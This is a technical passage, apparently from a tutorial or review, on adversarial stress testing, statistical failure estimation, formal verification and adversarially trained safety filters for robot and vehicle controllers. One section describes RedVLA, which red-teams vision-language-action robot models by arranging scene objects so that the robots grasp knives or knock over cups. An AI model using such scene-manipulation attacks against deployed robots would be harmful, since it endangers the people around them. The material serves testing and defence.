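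Averaging the listed results gives violation rates of 95 per cent for violations that are single events, 94 per cent for those that require repeated events, and 77 per cent for those that require one event to follow another. The paper's text gives 88.9 and 66.1 per cent for the last two groups, without explaining the difference.

The violations are also less repeatable than the headline figures suggest. When Zhang and colleagues reran the final scenes on the models they had optimised them for, a single trial caused the violation in 46 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model. For π0.5, a single trial caused it in 59.3 per cent of cases, and at least one of five trials did in 87.7 per cent. A likely reason is that the search stops at the first violation. The models' behaviour varies between runs, so some of these violations are partly luck.

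To exclude trivial failures, RedVLA requires that the robot can still complete its task. This resembles the responsibility rules for cars, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot could have avoided the violation. For example, a scene where the robot can reach its target only by knocking over a cup would meet the requirement as Zhang and colleagues write it. They argue that moving only the added object leaves a harmless way to do the task, which is plausible when there is enough room around it.

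They also tested π0 and π0.5 on real robot arms in three tasks that the robots normally completed more than 90 per cent of the time, but with a knife on the target object or cups along the arm's path. The robots grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80 per cent of trials, with ten trials per task.

Zhang and colleagues used the recorded runs to train a guard, a small network that reads π0's internal signals and stops the robot when it predicts a violation. The guard reduced the violation rate from 90.9 to 31.4 per cent on tasks included in its training and from 98.3 to 46.7 per cent on two others. It also lowered success on ordinary tasks by about 4 and 10 percentage points respectively. Repeating the search against the guarded robot would be a harder test, because the adversary could look for object positions that lead to violations the guard misses.

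### Signs of a failing search

The clearest sign that more training is unlikely to help is that every run ends without an exit and earns nearly the same total reward. The agent may receive reward only for exits, or the reward may have flattened out, as exp(−ρ) − 1 does at large ρ. A requirement can also combine quantities with very different scales, such as engine speed in thousands and car speed in tens, so that one hides changes in the other. ForeSee deals with this by optimising parts of the requirement separately.

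Adding a miss distance to the adversary's reward, to measure how close the system came to leaving the safe set, often restores the learning signal. A tester can also check the search on a controller with a known fault. If the adversary cannot find that fault, its failure to find others is weak evidence that none exist. The tester can also raise the disturbance limit until exits appear and then lower it in stages, starting each search from the adversary that succeeded at the previous stage.

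Repeated exits along almost the same trajectory are harder to interpret. Adaptive stress testing is meant to converge on the most likely failure, so repetition may mean that it has worked, but Koren and colleagues warn that it can also get stuck in a local optimum. Restarting the search from different random network weights helps distinguish these cases. If the restarts find different exits, no single search has covered the possibilities. If they all find the same one, the tester can stop rewarding that exit and search again for others.

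An adversary may also find exits only when the disturbance is at its limit. This is natural for the cart, since the strongest push towards the wall always does the most harm. In other systems, it can mean that the adversary has stopped trying moderate inputs. DDQN missed most violations of the first-gear rule because it chose extreme inputs, while A3C found violations in 75 per cent of attempts.

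A tester can see how much the exit depends on the limit by lowering the limit and searching again. The cart's adversary may report a full push of 0.5 m/s², but collisions remain possible down to 0.163 m/s², about a third of that. If the exits had disappeared at 0.49 m/s², the result would depend almost entirely on where the tester had set the limit. Rounding can also matter when a value is very close to a limit. In the 2026 competition, the validation program rejected some inputs because a throttle angle just below the forbidden value of 61.2 degrees became exactly 61.2 in the exported file.

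## Judging what a search has shown

A search either finds an exit from the safe set or uses up its budget without finding one. Neither result settles whether the controller is safe enough to use. An exit may depend on a flaw in the simulator or on a disturbance that never occurs in practice, and a search that finds none may only mean that the adversary was weak.

### Checking an exit

A tester should first replay the recorded starting state and disturbances without the adversary. If the simulator or controller has its own randomness, the exit from the safe set may recur in only some replays, as it did with the robot scenes in RedVLA. The tester should then report how often it recurs.

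An exit from the safe set can recur in every replay and still be caused by the simulator's arithmetic. Suppose a simulator moves a cart at each step by its speed at the start of the step, ignoring any change in speed during the step. A cart braking fully from 3 m/s should stop in 2.25 m, but with steps of 0.1 s the simulated cart needs 2.4 m. If it starts braking 2.3 m from the wall, it hits the wall in every replay. With steps of 0.01 s, it needs 2.265 m and stops before the wall.

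*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools that verify systems with neural-network controllers. One of them, CORA, starts by simulating random runs. A simulation alone does not prove a violation, so when a run violates the requirement, CORA recomputes it with sets certain to contain the true trajectory.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule for borderline cases. The organisers rerun every reported violation in one fixed software environment. If the network's output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported it keeps its points, but the result does not count against a rival tool that claims a proof. A tester can likewise treat an exit from the safe set with a tiny negative margin as a lead worth following up.

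The disturbance must also be physically possible. Limiting the strength of each push doesn't ensure this, because it still allows a wind that reverses at full strength every 0.1 s. In one of the benchmarks used by Sasaki and colleagues, an aircraft descends towards another about 130 feet below it. Neural networks issue an instruction every second, and the pilot chooses how hard to accelerate. With an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and a second tool, CROWN-Reach, prove the system safe if the pilot always picks the middle of the available accelerations. If the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together, both tools find a violation. At 19.5 feet per second the system is safe under both patterns of choice, and at 25.5 it is unsafe under both. Anyone who reports the violation at 22.5 feet per second has to argue that a pilot might really keep choosing the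 acceleration that causes it.

A tester should reread the requirement to see what a violation means. In the same benchmark, the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically during the first ten seconds, when they are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so a violation is not yet a near collision.

The simulator may also be inaccurate in the region where the exit happens, because exits often involve high speeds, steep angles or hard contact, for which engineers may have little data. The controller's timing can also affect the result. Three of the tools prove that a neural network brings a pendulum into the required range within half a second, if the network updates its torque every 0.05 s. The fourth, immrax, can only model a network that updates continuously, and it finds a violation from a corner of the same starting region. A tester can vary the delay, friction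 and mass within their uncertainty and see whether the exit persists. If a small change removes it, the tester needs measurements from the real machine before attributing the exit to the controller.

If a computer can calculate the safety value function, the tester can use it to check whether any controller could have avoided the exit. For larger systems, the tester can give an optimiser the recorded disturbance in advance and have it search for safe control inputs, as in max-min optimal control. If a complete search finds no safe inputs, the exit was unavoidable. If it finds some, a real controller may still have been unable to avoid the exit, because it has to act without information about future disturbances. For example, when a drone has to pass a pillar, an optimiser with the recorded gusts can always choose the side away from the next one.

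### Success rates and failure rates

The last check is how likely the exit is in operation, which the adversary's success rate does not measure. Suppose an exit needs four gusts in a row, each with a natural probability of 0.05, and the adversary picks each gust with probability 0.8. The sequence occurs in 41 per cent of the adversary's runs (0.8⁴). If gusts are independent, it occurs naturally once in 160,000 attempts (0.05⁴).

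That figure is for one particular set of four steps. A run of 100 steps has 97 places where the sequence could start, so the probability per run may be as high as 0.06 per cent. The assumption that gusts are independent matters even more. If each gust raises the probability of another at the next step to 0.5, the probability of gusts at all four steps is 0.05 × 0.5³, or 0.00625, which is a thousand times the original figure.

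*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), due in November, presents methods for validating safety-critical systems in a common framework.

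Importance sampling uses the adversary's runs to estimate the natural probability. It gives each exit a weight equal to the natural probability of the run's disturbances, p, divided by the probability that the adversary produces them, q:

P(exit) ≈ (1/N) Σ 1[run i exits] · p(wᵢ)/q(wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the whole disturbance sequence of run i, and the bracket is 1 if the run has an exit and 0 otherwise. For continuous disturbances, p and q are probability densities. In the gust example, each exit has a weight of (0.05/0.8)⁴, or 1/65,536. The adversary causes about 41 exits in 100 runs, so the estimate is 41/(100 × 65,536), or 0.00000626, which is very close to the right answer. Its standard error is about 12 per cent. Ordinary simulation would need about 11 million runs for the same precision.

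### When the weights mislead

The calculation goes wrong if the adversary rarely or never produces one type of exit. Suppose a certain pattern of sensor errors also makes the system fail. The pattern has a natural probability of 0.001, but the adversary produces it only once in a million runs. In 99 out of 100 tests of 10,000 runs, the pattern never appears. The estimate stays near 0.00000625, about 160 times too low, and the data show no sign of a problem. In the remaining test, one exit with a weight of 1,000 raises the estimate to 0.1, which is 100 times too high. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) also warns about sampling distributions that cover failures poorly.

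Long runs make this worse because the weights multiply across steps. Suppose pushes follow a normal distribution and the adversary shifts their average by half a standard deviation at 100 steps that have no effect on the exit. Those steps alone multiply the average squared weight by e²⁵, or about 72 billion. If the tester knew which steps these were, drawing natural pushes there would remove the problem.

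An adversary that varies its pushes too little is also a bad source of samples. If both distributions are normal and the adversary's standard deviation is less than about 71 per cent of the natural distribution's, the variance of the weights is infinite. Training tends to make a policy less random, so an adversary that causes an exit every time may be useless for estimating how often exits happen. In *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2025) report that their earlier method, which built the sampling distribution from a trained adversary, was unstable in this way.

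A random walk through failing runs can replace the weights. The walk starts from an exit found by the adversary and proposes a random change to the disturbance sequence. It rejects the change if the run no longer ends in an exit. Otherwise, it always accepts the change if the new sequence has a higher natural density than the old one, and if not, it accepts with a probability equal to the new density divided by the old. Over time, the walk visits exits in proportion to their natural probability, so it also shows what a typical failure looks like.

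To estimate how often exits occur, Lipkis and Agogino run such walks on a family of distributions between the natural one and the one limited to runs with an exit. They multiply the natural density by exp(βd/ln θ), where d is the smallest distance to failure during the run and β is a constant. Near θ = 0 the factor is close to 1 and all runs count, while near θ = 1 only runs with an exit do. Adding up the changes as θ goes from 0 to 1 gives the logarithm of the exit probability, which suits very small probabilities. In tests on two simple problems, the method had a small upward bias that shrank with more samples. A walk that makes small changes may still fail to get from one kind of exit to another.

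A simpler protection is to draw only a share α of the runs from the adversary and the rest from natural disturbances. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when α = 0.5. In 10,000 such runs, the neglected sensor errors would appear about five times, each with a weight close to 2, and the estimate would be about 0.001. The tester has to choose between the two sources once per run, because choosing again at every step limits only each step's weight to 2, and the weight of a 100-step run could then reach 2¹⁰⁰.

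### An estimate for a braking car

In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use this mixture to check a set of starting states that a simplified model classifies as safe. The disturbance here is the choice of starting state. They train a statistical model to predict which states lead to failure, mostly by testing states near the boundary it currently predicts. They then enclose the predicted failures in a polytope, a region with flat sides, and draw a share α of the samples from it and the rest from the whole set.

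The first test has one car braking behind another. The set of starting states is based on the car braking at 8 m/s², but in the simulation it manages only 3 m/s². This lengthens its stopping distance at 20 m/s from 25 m to 67 m. Each run lasts 10 s, and a collision counts as a failure.

Weighted results are not simple passes and failures, so the usual binomial confidence limits do not apply to them. Dietrich and colleagues derive an upper limit that holds with confidence 1 − β:

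Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Z̄ is the average weighted result, V is its sample variance and W is the largest possible weight. In the car test, the gap between this limit and the true failure probability shrank roughly as 1/N, compared with roughly 1/√N for ordinary sampling with a binomial limit. Ten times as many runs therefore reduce the first gap to about a tenth and the second to about a third. The choice of α made almost no difference.

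The advantage is smaller for rare failures than these rates suggest, because the last term does not depend on how rare they are. With a true failure probability of 0.001, α = 0.5 and a polytope that matches the failure region perfectly, the weighted estimate after 10,000 runs has a standard error of about 1 per cent of its value, compared with 32 per cent for ordinary sampling. But its guaranteed limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.0027, while ordinary sampling with the expected ten failures gives 0.0017. The weighted limit becomes tighter only after about 100,000 runs.

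High-dimensional disturbances are harder to target. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) builds the sampling distribution from several clusters, each varying mainly along a few directions. Its test cases include a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

### When no exit turns up

When every run stays inside the safe set, the controller may be safe, or the adversary may be too weak to find a violation. Some networks in VNN-COMP are built to expose this confusion. Its SoundnessBench problems contain planted violations that standard gradient-based searches have difficulty finding, so anyone who concludes that these networks are safe because a search found nothing is wrong.

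Statistics can still put a limit on the exit probability. If it is p and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no exit in N runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If 50 independent runs produce no exits from the safe set, the exit probability is at most 5.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If the true probability were higher, fewer than 5 in 100 such 50-run tests would end without an exit. For N runs without an exit, the upper limit is approximately 3/N. Lowering it to 1 per cent takes 299 runs without an exit, 0.1 per cent takes 2,995, and one in a million takes about 3 million. A single exit in 50 runs raises the limit to 9.1 per cent.

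The limit applies only to the disturbance policy and starting states that the tester sampled. The cart whose controller makes no allowance for pushes crashes in about 2 per cent of runs with random pushes, so about 36 per cent of 50-run tests record no collision. The limit of 5.8 per cent from such a test is correct for random pushes, but it does not apply to the steady push that makes the same cart crash every time.

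Runs from the adversary's training can't be used to put a statistical limit on the exit probability, because the policy changes as it learns and each version depends on earlier runs. The tester has to freeze the adversary and collect new runs. If half of these use natural disturbances, the weights are at most 2, so the exit probability under natural conditions is at most twice that of the mixture. If none of 50 mixed runs leaves the safe set, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is 5.8 per cent for the mixture and therefore 11.6 per cent for natural conditions.

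Testing many controllers also weakens the result. A controller with an exit probability of 5.8 per cent passes a 50-run test one time in 20. If a team tests 20 controllers with this exit probability, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The team should use new runs to test the controller it finally picks.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification covers every run from a given set of starting states. The tools in Sasaki and colleagues' comparison start with a box of these states and, for each control step in the period being checked, compute a set that contains every state the system can reach during that step. If none of these sets overlaps the failure set, the controller is safe in the model for that period. The table shows results for three of the tools.

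| System | State variables | Period | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another | 6 | 5 s | Proof in 3 s | Proof in 3 s | Proof in 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | No answer | Proof in 67 s | Proof in 14 min |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Proof in 33 s | Proof in 58 min | No answer |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No answer | Not listed | No answer |

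The computed sets are larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow with each step until the computed sets touch the failure set even though no trajectory does. A failed proof is therefore not evidence that the system can leave the safe set. Splitting the starting box into smaller boxes helps, and CROWN-Reach used 1,024 for the quadrotor. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only from a box a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, which has a trillionth of the volume.

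The controllers in these problems have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Networks tested on their own can be far larger. The biggest in VNN-COMP has 138 million parameters, and the task is to determine whether small changes to an image can change its answer. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding violations of 1,182. But each of these problems involves only one pass through the network. In Sasaki and colleagues' set, the controller for a cart balancing a pole runs 500 times in ten seconds, and CORA proved that the system settles as required only after the box of starting states was shrunk to 40 per cent of its width in each dimension.

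The way a controller is trained can make a proof about it easier. For a robot that has to drive around an obstacle, CORA needed 412 s for the proof with a conventionally trained controller and 2.3 s with one trained on whole sets of uncertain states.

A proof also depends on which disturbances the model includes. Apart from the pilot's choices in the aircraft problem, only one of the 12 benchmarks has a disturbance in its equations of motion. That disturbance changes a small vehicle's acceleration by at most 0.0001. JuliaReach treats it as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an adversary that varies it during the run.

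Most of these proofs cover only a few seconds of the system's behavior. A safety certificate, such as a control barrier function, can extend the guarantee to all future time, and VNN-COMP includes some learned certificates. Their designers combine the certificate, the controller and the dynamics into one network, and the tools check the certificate's conditions on a bounded region of the state space. These systems have two to six state variables. In a related quadrotor stability problem, a small network trained to imitate the dynamics replaces the equations of motion, so the proof applies to that network's approximation rather than to the equations themselves.

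The tool itself also has to be correct. Ladner and colleagues list eight of the 13 tools with at least one wrong result or missing counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which an AI coding assistant wrote for its developers, had none. However, a false proof is usually discovered only when another tool finds a valid violation. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of having tools produce proofs that a separate program can check.

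Simulations suggest that the docking spacecraft's controller is safe, but none of the tools has proved this for all the starting states. JuliaReach has proved it for half the range of starting velocities in each direction. For the full range, a tester could draw 2,995 starting states at random and simulate each. If none led to a violation, the tester could be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.1 per cent of starting states lead to one. This is much weaker than a proof, but the number of simulations needed does not depend on the controller's size.

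## Using the adversary to train a safer controller

A tester who finds an avoidable exit can add the recorded disturbance to the controller's training. The controller then learns to withstand it, but the next search may find a different exit. In joint training, the adversary keeps looking for new exits while the controller learns.

### Training both sides at once

The controller and the adversary play the zero-sum game described by the Isaacs equation, and the score is the smallest safety margin during the run. If both learn to play optimally, the controller keeps the system inside the safe set from every state where that is possible.

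In 2023, *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* and ISAACS both used neural networks to approximate this game. Several later methods build on ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety), by Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac. It trains three networks, a critic and two actors. The critic Q(x, u, w) estimates the smallest margin that will follow if the controller chooses u and the adversary chooses w in state x. The actors can share this critic because the one that supplies u is trained to raise its estimate and the one that supplies w is trained to lower it.

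Training repeats these steps:

1. Both actors act in the simulator, with some randomness. The program stores the state, the two inputs, the next state x′ and its margin g(x′).
2. The program draws stored steps at random and moves the critic's estimate for each towards a target.
3. It adjusts the adversary's actor to choose disturbances with a lower Q.
4. It adjusts the controller's actor to choose inputs with a higher Q. This happens less often than the updates to the critic and the adversary.
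5. It saves versions of both actors and keeps a leaderboard of past opponents.

Oh and colleagues, who train their networks in a similar way, write the target in step 2 as

(1 − γ) g(x′) + γ min{ g(x′), Q(x′, u′, w′) }

where u′ and w′ are the inputs that the current actors would choose in x′. This is the discounted safety equation with the two actors in place of the exact maximum and minimum. If the next margin is 0.6, the critic's estimate from there is 0.4 and γ is 0.99, the target is 0.006 + 0.396 = 0.402.

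Step 3 updates the adversary frequently because the target reflects the worst case only if the current adversary can find it. With too few updates, the adversary no longer finds the worst reply to the controller's latest policy, so the critic overestimates the margin. The controller then learns to take risks that a better adversary would exploit.

### When the two sides chase each other

Joint training can cycle through the same strategies. For example, a standing robot may have to resist pushes from the left and the right. While the adversary pushes from the left, the controller learns to lean left, which makes a push from the right more damaging. The adversary then switches sides, the controller learns to lean right, and the robot becomes vulnerable on the left again. A leaderboard can break the cycle because a controller that leans right still has to face the earlier adversary that pushed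 from the left.

The size of the updates can also decide whether training settles. Let each policy have a single parameter, θ for the controller and ψ for the adversary, and let the score be

J = ½θ² + 2θψ + ½ψ²

The controller changes θ in the direction that raises J, and the adversary changes ψ in the direction that lowers it. For a given θ, the adversary's best reply is ψ = −2θ, which leaves a score of −1.5θ². This score is highest at θ = 0, so the solution is θ = ψ = 0.

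If both players start at θ = 1 and ψ = 0 and change their parameters at the same time, by 0.05 times the slope of J at each step, they circle the solution in slowly growing loops and never reach it. If the adversary's steps are five times as large, the distance from the solution falls from 1 to about 0.014 in 50 steps. The larger steps keep the adversary close to its best reply, so the controller's updates reflect roughly the score it would get against that reply.

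*MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to games with a critic. An ordinary critic update doesn't account for how both actors will respond to the new critic. MAGICS estimates their responses and includes the effect in the critic's update. With the actor-critic algorithm A2C, this made an update take about 5.5 times as much computation. With SAC, another actor-critic algorithm, it took about 10.5 times as much, or 1.8 times with an approximation.

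The paper proves that training converges to a local equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. At such an equilibrium, the adversary cannot lower the score by slightly changing its policy, and the controller cannot raise it by slightly changing its own once the adversary has responded. The proof requires the adversary's learning rate to exceed the controller's by a large enough factor, and the critic's to shrink faster than both. ISAACS, by contrast, updates its critic often. The proof also assumes smooth objectives and errors that average to zero. The smoothness assumption may fail for a safety critic because its target contains a minimum, which creates kinks.

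The controller at a local equilibrium can still be poor. A disturbance policy far from the trained one could still cause an exit, and the theorem gives no practical way to tell whether training has started close enough to the equilibrium. The theorem explains why a faster adversary can stop the circling. A related result shows that a fast enough adversary makes stopping points other than local equilibria unstable, so small random errors push training away from them.

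Wang and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum that the controller must swing upright and hold within 10 degrees of vertical. They trained one controller-adversary pair with MAGICS, one with only the faster adversary, and one with equal learning rates and an ordinary critic. Each controller then played 500 games against each adversary. The table gives the percentage of games the controller won when all three pairs used A2C.

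| Controller | MAGICS adversary | Adversary from faster-adversary training | Adversary from equal-rate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 78.8 | 67.4 | 74.6 |
| Faster adversary only | 36.4 | 40.6 | 38.2 |
| Equal learning rates | 59.6 | 58.0 | 53.0 |

The MAGICS controller did best against all three adversaries. The faster adversary alone produced a worse controller than equal learning rates did, so the gain came from combining it with the new critic update. The table doesn't support Wang and colleagues' claim that the MAGICS adversary soundly defeats the other controllers, because the controller trained with equal learning rates won more games against that adversary than against its own. The difference between the two controllers was much smaller with SAC, where the MAGICS controller won 63 to 81 per cent of its games and the equal-rate controller won 60 to 80 per cent.

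The MAGICS paper also compares MAGICS with ISAACS on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. Both controllers trained in simulation against pulling forces of up to 50 newtons. A person then tugged the robot from different angles. The MAGICS controller kept it from falling for the full 25 seconds, with a peak force above 120 newtons, while the ISAACS controller failed under a lower peak force. This shows that a policy trained against a simulated adversary can work on a real machine, even under stronger forces than it trained on. The test is weak evidence about which method is better, because the paper reports no repeated trials and a person cannot pull in exactly the same way twice.

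### From a trained controller to a safety filter

A controller trained only to keep the robot safe will not perform the robot's task. Engineers therefore use this controller as the fallback in a safety filter and have another controller perform the task. A switching filter applies the task controller's action if the next state would have V ≥ 0 under the worst disturbance. Otherwise it applies the fallback action.

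For the cart that brakes or accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and faces pushes of up to 0.5 m/s², V is d − v²/3 when it moves towards the wall. When the cart is 4 m from the wall and moving towards it at 3 m/s, V is 1 m. If the task controller proposes full acceleration, the worst push would leave V at 0.17 m after 0.1 s, so the filter allows it. After that 0.1 s, the same proposal would make V negative, so the filter switches the cart from full acceleration to full braking. V is also now so small that a learned critic that overestimates it by 0.2 m could let the cart enter a state from which the adversary can force a collision.

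Oh and colleagues replace the switch with a condition that they call a Q-CBF constraint, because it applies the idea of a control barrier function to a Q-function:

min over w of Q(x, u, w) ≥ β(V(x))

Here β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r. With β(r) = 0.9r, the system may lose at most a tenth of its safety value in one step. Among the inputs that meet the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the task controller's proposal. For the cart at 4 m and 3 m/s, the condition requires braking of at least 1.49 m/s², so the cart starts to slow down while V is still 1 m.

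If V and Q are exact, at least one action meets the filter's condition at every state in the robust safe set. The fallback action always does, because it keeps the worst-case value from falling, and any action that meets the condition leads to another state in the set. The filter doesn't need the equations of motion at runtime because Q already includes the effect of the action. A standard control barrier function needs them to predict how fast h will fall.

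The minimum over w is too slow to compute at every step for a complex robot, so the filter uses a trained adversary to predict the worst disturbance. An adversary trained against one controller may fail to predict the worst disturbance for inputs that this controller would never use, and the filter considers many such inputs. If the predicted disturbance is too mild, the filter could accept a dangerous input. Oh and colleagues therefore train a further adversary that receives the proposed input, using controllers saved from several training runs. Their robustness result for the learned filter covers only disturbance policies whose network parameters are close to those of this adversary.

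They first tested the method on the pendulum that must stay within 60 degrees of upright. Its angular acceleration is

10 sin θ + u/2 + (F/2) cos θ

where θ is the angle from upright, the control u is between −20 and 20, and the disturbance F is between −2 and 2. Their plot shows that the region where the learned V is non-negative nearly matches the robust safe set computed on a grid. It is much larger than the region given by a barrier function designed by hand, which assumes that braking is as weak everywhere as it is at 60 degrees. From upright, that function accepts speeds only up to 0.98 radians per second, although the equations of motion allow the controller to recover from about 3.0. A larger region lets a filter leave more of the task controller's actions unchanged.

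The harder test used a simulated Unitree Go2 with 36 state variables. The controller moved its 12 joints, and the adversary applied a force of up to 50 newtons anywhere on the torso, in any direction. A run failed if any monitored corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground. The robot stayed safe in 8 of 50 runs with the task controller alone, which only followed a path, in 19 with the switching filter, and in all 50 with the Q-CBF filter. The switching filter often alternated between the task and fallback actions and kept the robot from making much progress. The Q-CBF filter made smaller changes, and the robot kept walking forward.

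The 5.8 per cent limit for 50 runs without an exit applies here only to the adversary used in the test. The Q-CBF filter used that same adversary to predict disturbances, whereas the switching filter relied on a fallback trained with a different one. Part of the gap between 38 and 100 per cent may therefore come from better predictions rather than smoother intervention. Training a new adversary against the finished Q-CBF filter would test this, as would trials on the real robot, since all these runs were simulated.

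### Training the adversary first

*Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, 2023) introduces AdvEx-RL, which trains two policies in sequence rather than in a game against each other. The first, an adversary, controls the machine directly and tries to violate safety as much as possible. The second, a safety policy, learns to behave as differently from the adversary as it can while choosing actions with a low estimated cost of violations. At runtime, the safety policy takes over when the adversary's critic estimates an expected cost above a threshold for the proposed action.

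This critic measures what would happen if the worst possible controller took over, whereas V measures what the best possible controller could still prevent. No controller can stop the cart in time if it is 2 m from the wall and moving towards it at 3 m/s, but the cart is safe if it is standing still 30 cm from the wall. A policy that accelerates towards the wall as hard as it can hits it during the sixth time step in both cases, so its critic gives the two states the same value, and no threshold on that value can separate them.

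Rahman and colleagues assume that every state has at least one action that can lead to a neighbouring safe state, which is false for the cart that can no longer stop. They compared AdvEx-RL with seven other methods and reported that it had an average safety score above 75 per cent when they varied the dynamics. The score is the share of the maximum run length that passes before the first violation. A run that fails halfway through scores 50 per cent, so a tester cannot work out from the average how many runs were safe.

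AdvEx-RL also shares a weakness with other switching filters. After the safety policy rescues the machine, the task policy may steer it back into the same danger. Rahman and colleagues call this a deadlock and suggest that it can be acceptable temporarily while an expensive robot waits for a human operator.

### One value for task and safety

A task controller that learns without regard to safety will keep proposing actions that the filter has to correct. Rao and colleagues avoid this by training one policy for both purposes. Their October 2026 paper defines a joint value Q by the equation

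Q(x, u, w) = (1 − γ) min{ r, g(x) } + γ min{ r + E[max over u′ of min over w′ of Q(x′, u′, w′)], S(x, u, w) }

where r is the task reward for the step and S is the safety value of the current policy. The first term is small when γ is close to 1. In the second, the lower of the task value and the safety value counts. However much reward an action promises, its joint value is low if the policy is likely to leave the safe set afterwards.

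The choice between safe actions depends on the scale of the margin. In this example, the designer multiplies g by K, and each joint value is the lower of the task and safety values.

| Action | Task value | Safety value, K = 1 | Joint value, K = 1 | Safety value, K = 20 | Joint value, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush to the bench | 50 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −10 | −10 |
| Drive briskly | 30 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 30 |
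| Creep | 10 | 3 | 3 | 60 | 10 |

The policy never rushes, because scaling cannot make a negative safety value positive. With K = 1, it creeps along, because the safety value is the lower of the two values for every action. With K = 20, the safety value no longer limits the safe actions, so the policy chooses the safe action with more reward.

S describes the policy that follows from Q, and S in turn caps Q. If either is held fixed, updating the other is a contraction. But when two actions have almost the same Q, a tiny change in Q can switch the policy from one to the other and make S jump. Rao and colleagues therefore use two timescales, updating S with large steps and Q with much smaller ones, so that S can catch up with each change of policy.

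They prove two main results for systems with finitely many states, actions and disturbances. Once the joint value gives a policy that keeps the system in the robust safe set, the idealised learning process never moves to one that doesn't. If the learning ends up close enough to such values, it also converges to the highest task reward that any safe policy can guarantee. The second result requires K to be at least

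(2 − γ) R / ((1 − γ) δ)

where R is the largest possible reward for one step and δ is the smallest safety value, before scaling, that any of these safe policies has inside the robust safe set. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, K must be at least 2,020. Such a large factor can make neural network training unstable, and Rao and colleagues advise setting K as high as is practical. If δ is zero, no finite K is enough, although under a further condition the loss of reward shrinks to zero as K grows.

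The proof also assumes that the update target is correct on average, which can fail when the next state is random. Suppose the next joint value is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the reward is zero and S is 1. The expected next value is 1, so the minimum in the equation is 1. An algorithm that takes the minimum for one sampled state at a time gets 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, which averages 0.5. The proof therefore applies directly to deterministic simulators but requires a better estimate for random ones.

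For larger problems, Rao and colleagues use neural networks in an algorithm, JointSAC, that closely follows ISAACS. They tested it on 11 simulated control tasks with an adversary that tried to cause violations or stop the robot from making progress. For each task, they trained five policies and ran each 300 times. For some tasks, the table gives the average reward and, in brackets, the average cost of violations. The last column shows results for a standard method that subtracts a weighted cost from the reward.

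| Task | JointSAC | Switching filter | SAC with weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 999 (0.00) | 1,000 (0.00) | 1,000 (0.00) |
| Hopping robot | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 755 (0.40) |
| Two-legged robot with a speed limit | 1,842 (0.01) | 547 (0.35) | 462 (0.76) |
| Running robot with a speed limit | 1,783 (0.00) | 986 (0.01) | 2,256 (0.15) |

JointSAC earned more reward than the switching filter on 10 of the 11 tasks. Its safety advantage is less consistent. Each method had an average cost of zero, to two decimal places, on seven tasks. JointSAC was less safe than the filter on the hopping robot and on one of its speed-limited versions, but clearly safer on the two-legged robot with a speed limit. Even a cost of 0.03 falls short of the proof's guarantee of no violations. Rao and colleagues also assume that the controller observes the full state, which a robot with only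 cameras does not.

### Disturbances that nobody listed

These methods protect the system only against disturbances that the adversary could use in training. The Go2, for example, trained against a force on its torso, which is little evidence that it can handle ice under its feet. The designer could let the adversary vary friction too, but a large enough set of disturbances may leave the controller with no safe states. Some disturbances are also hard to describe. When a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, the result depends on the oil between the egg and the spatula, which neither the robot nor the designer can easily measure.

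*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) has the adversary change the robot's predictions instead of applying a force. The method, LUCID, starts with a world model, a neural network trained on recorded camera images and actions to predict what will happen next. The model compresses the images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts a probability distribution for the next latent state. If the same movement sometimes drops an egg and sometimes doesn't, the distribution should allow for both outcomes. LUCID's adversary shifts this distribution towards outcomes with a lower safety value, and the controller learns to stay safe despite the shift.

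Without limits, the adversary could make the model predict that the egg leaps off the spatula for no reason. LUCID therefore penalises the adversary when the shifted distribution is too far from the original one or the predicted state is too unlike those in the training data. Seo and Bajcsy set the threshold for each penalty using recorded runs that the model did not train on. They take the largest deviation in each run and set the threshold high enough to cover a chosen share of the runs. This procedure, called conformal prediction, guarantees that coverage on average if new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

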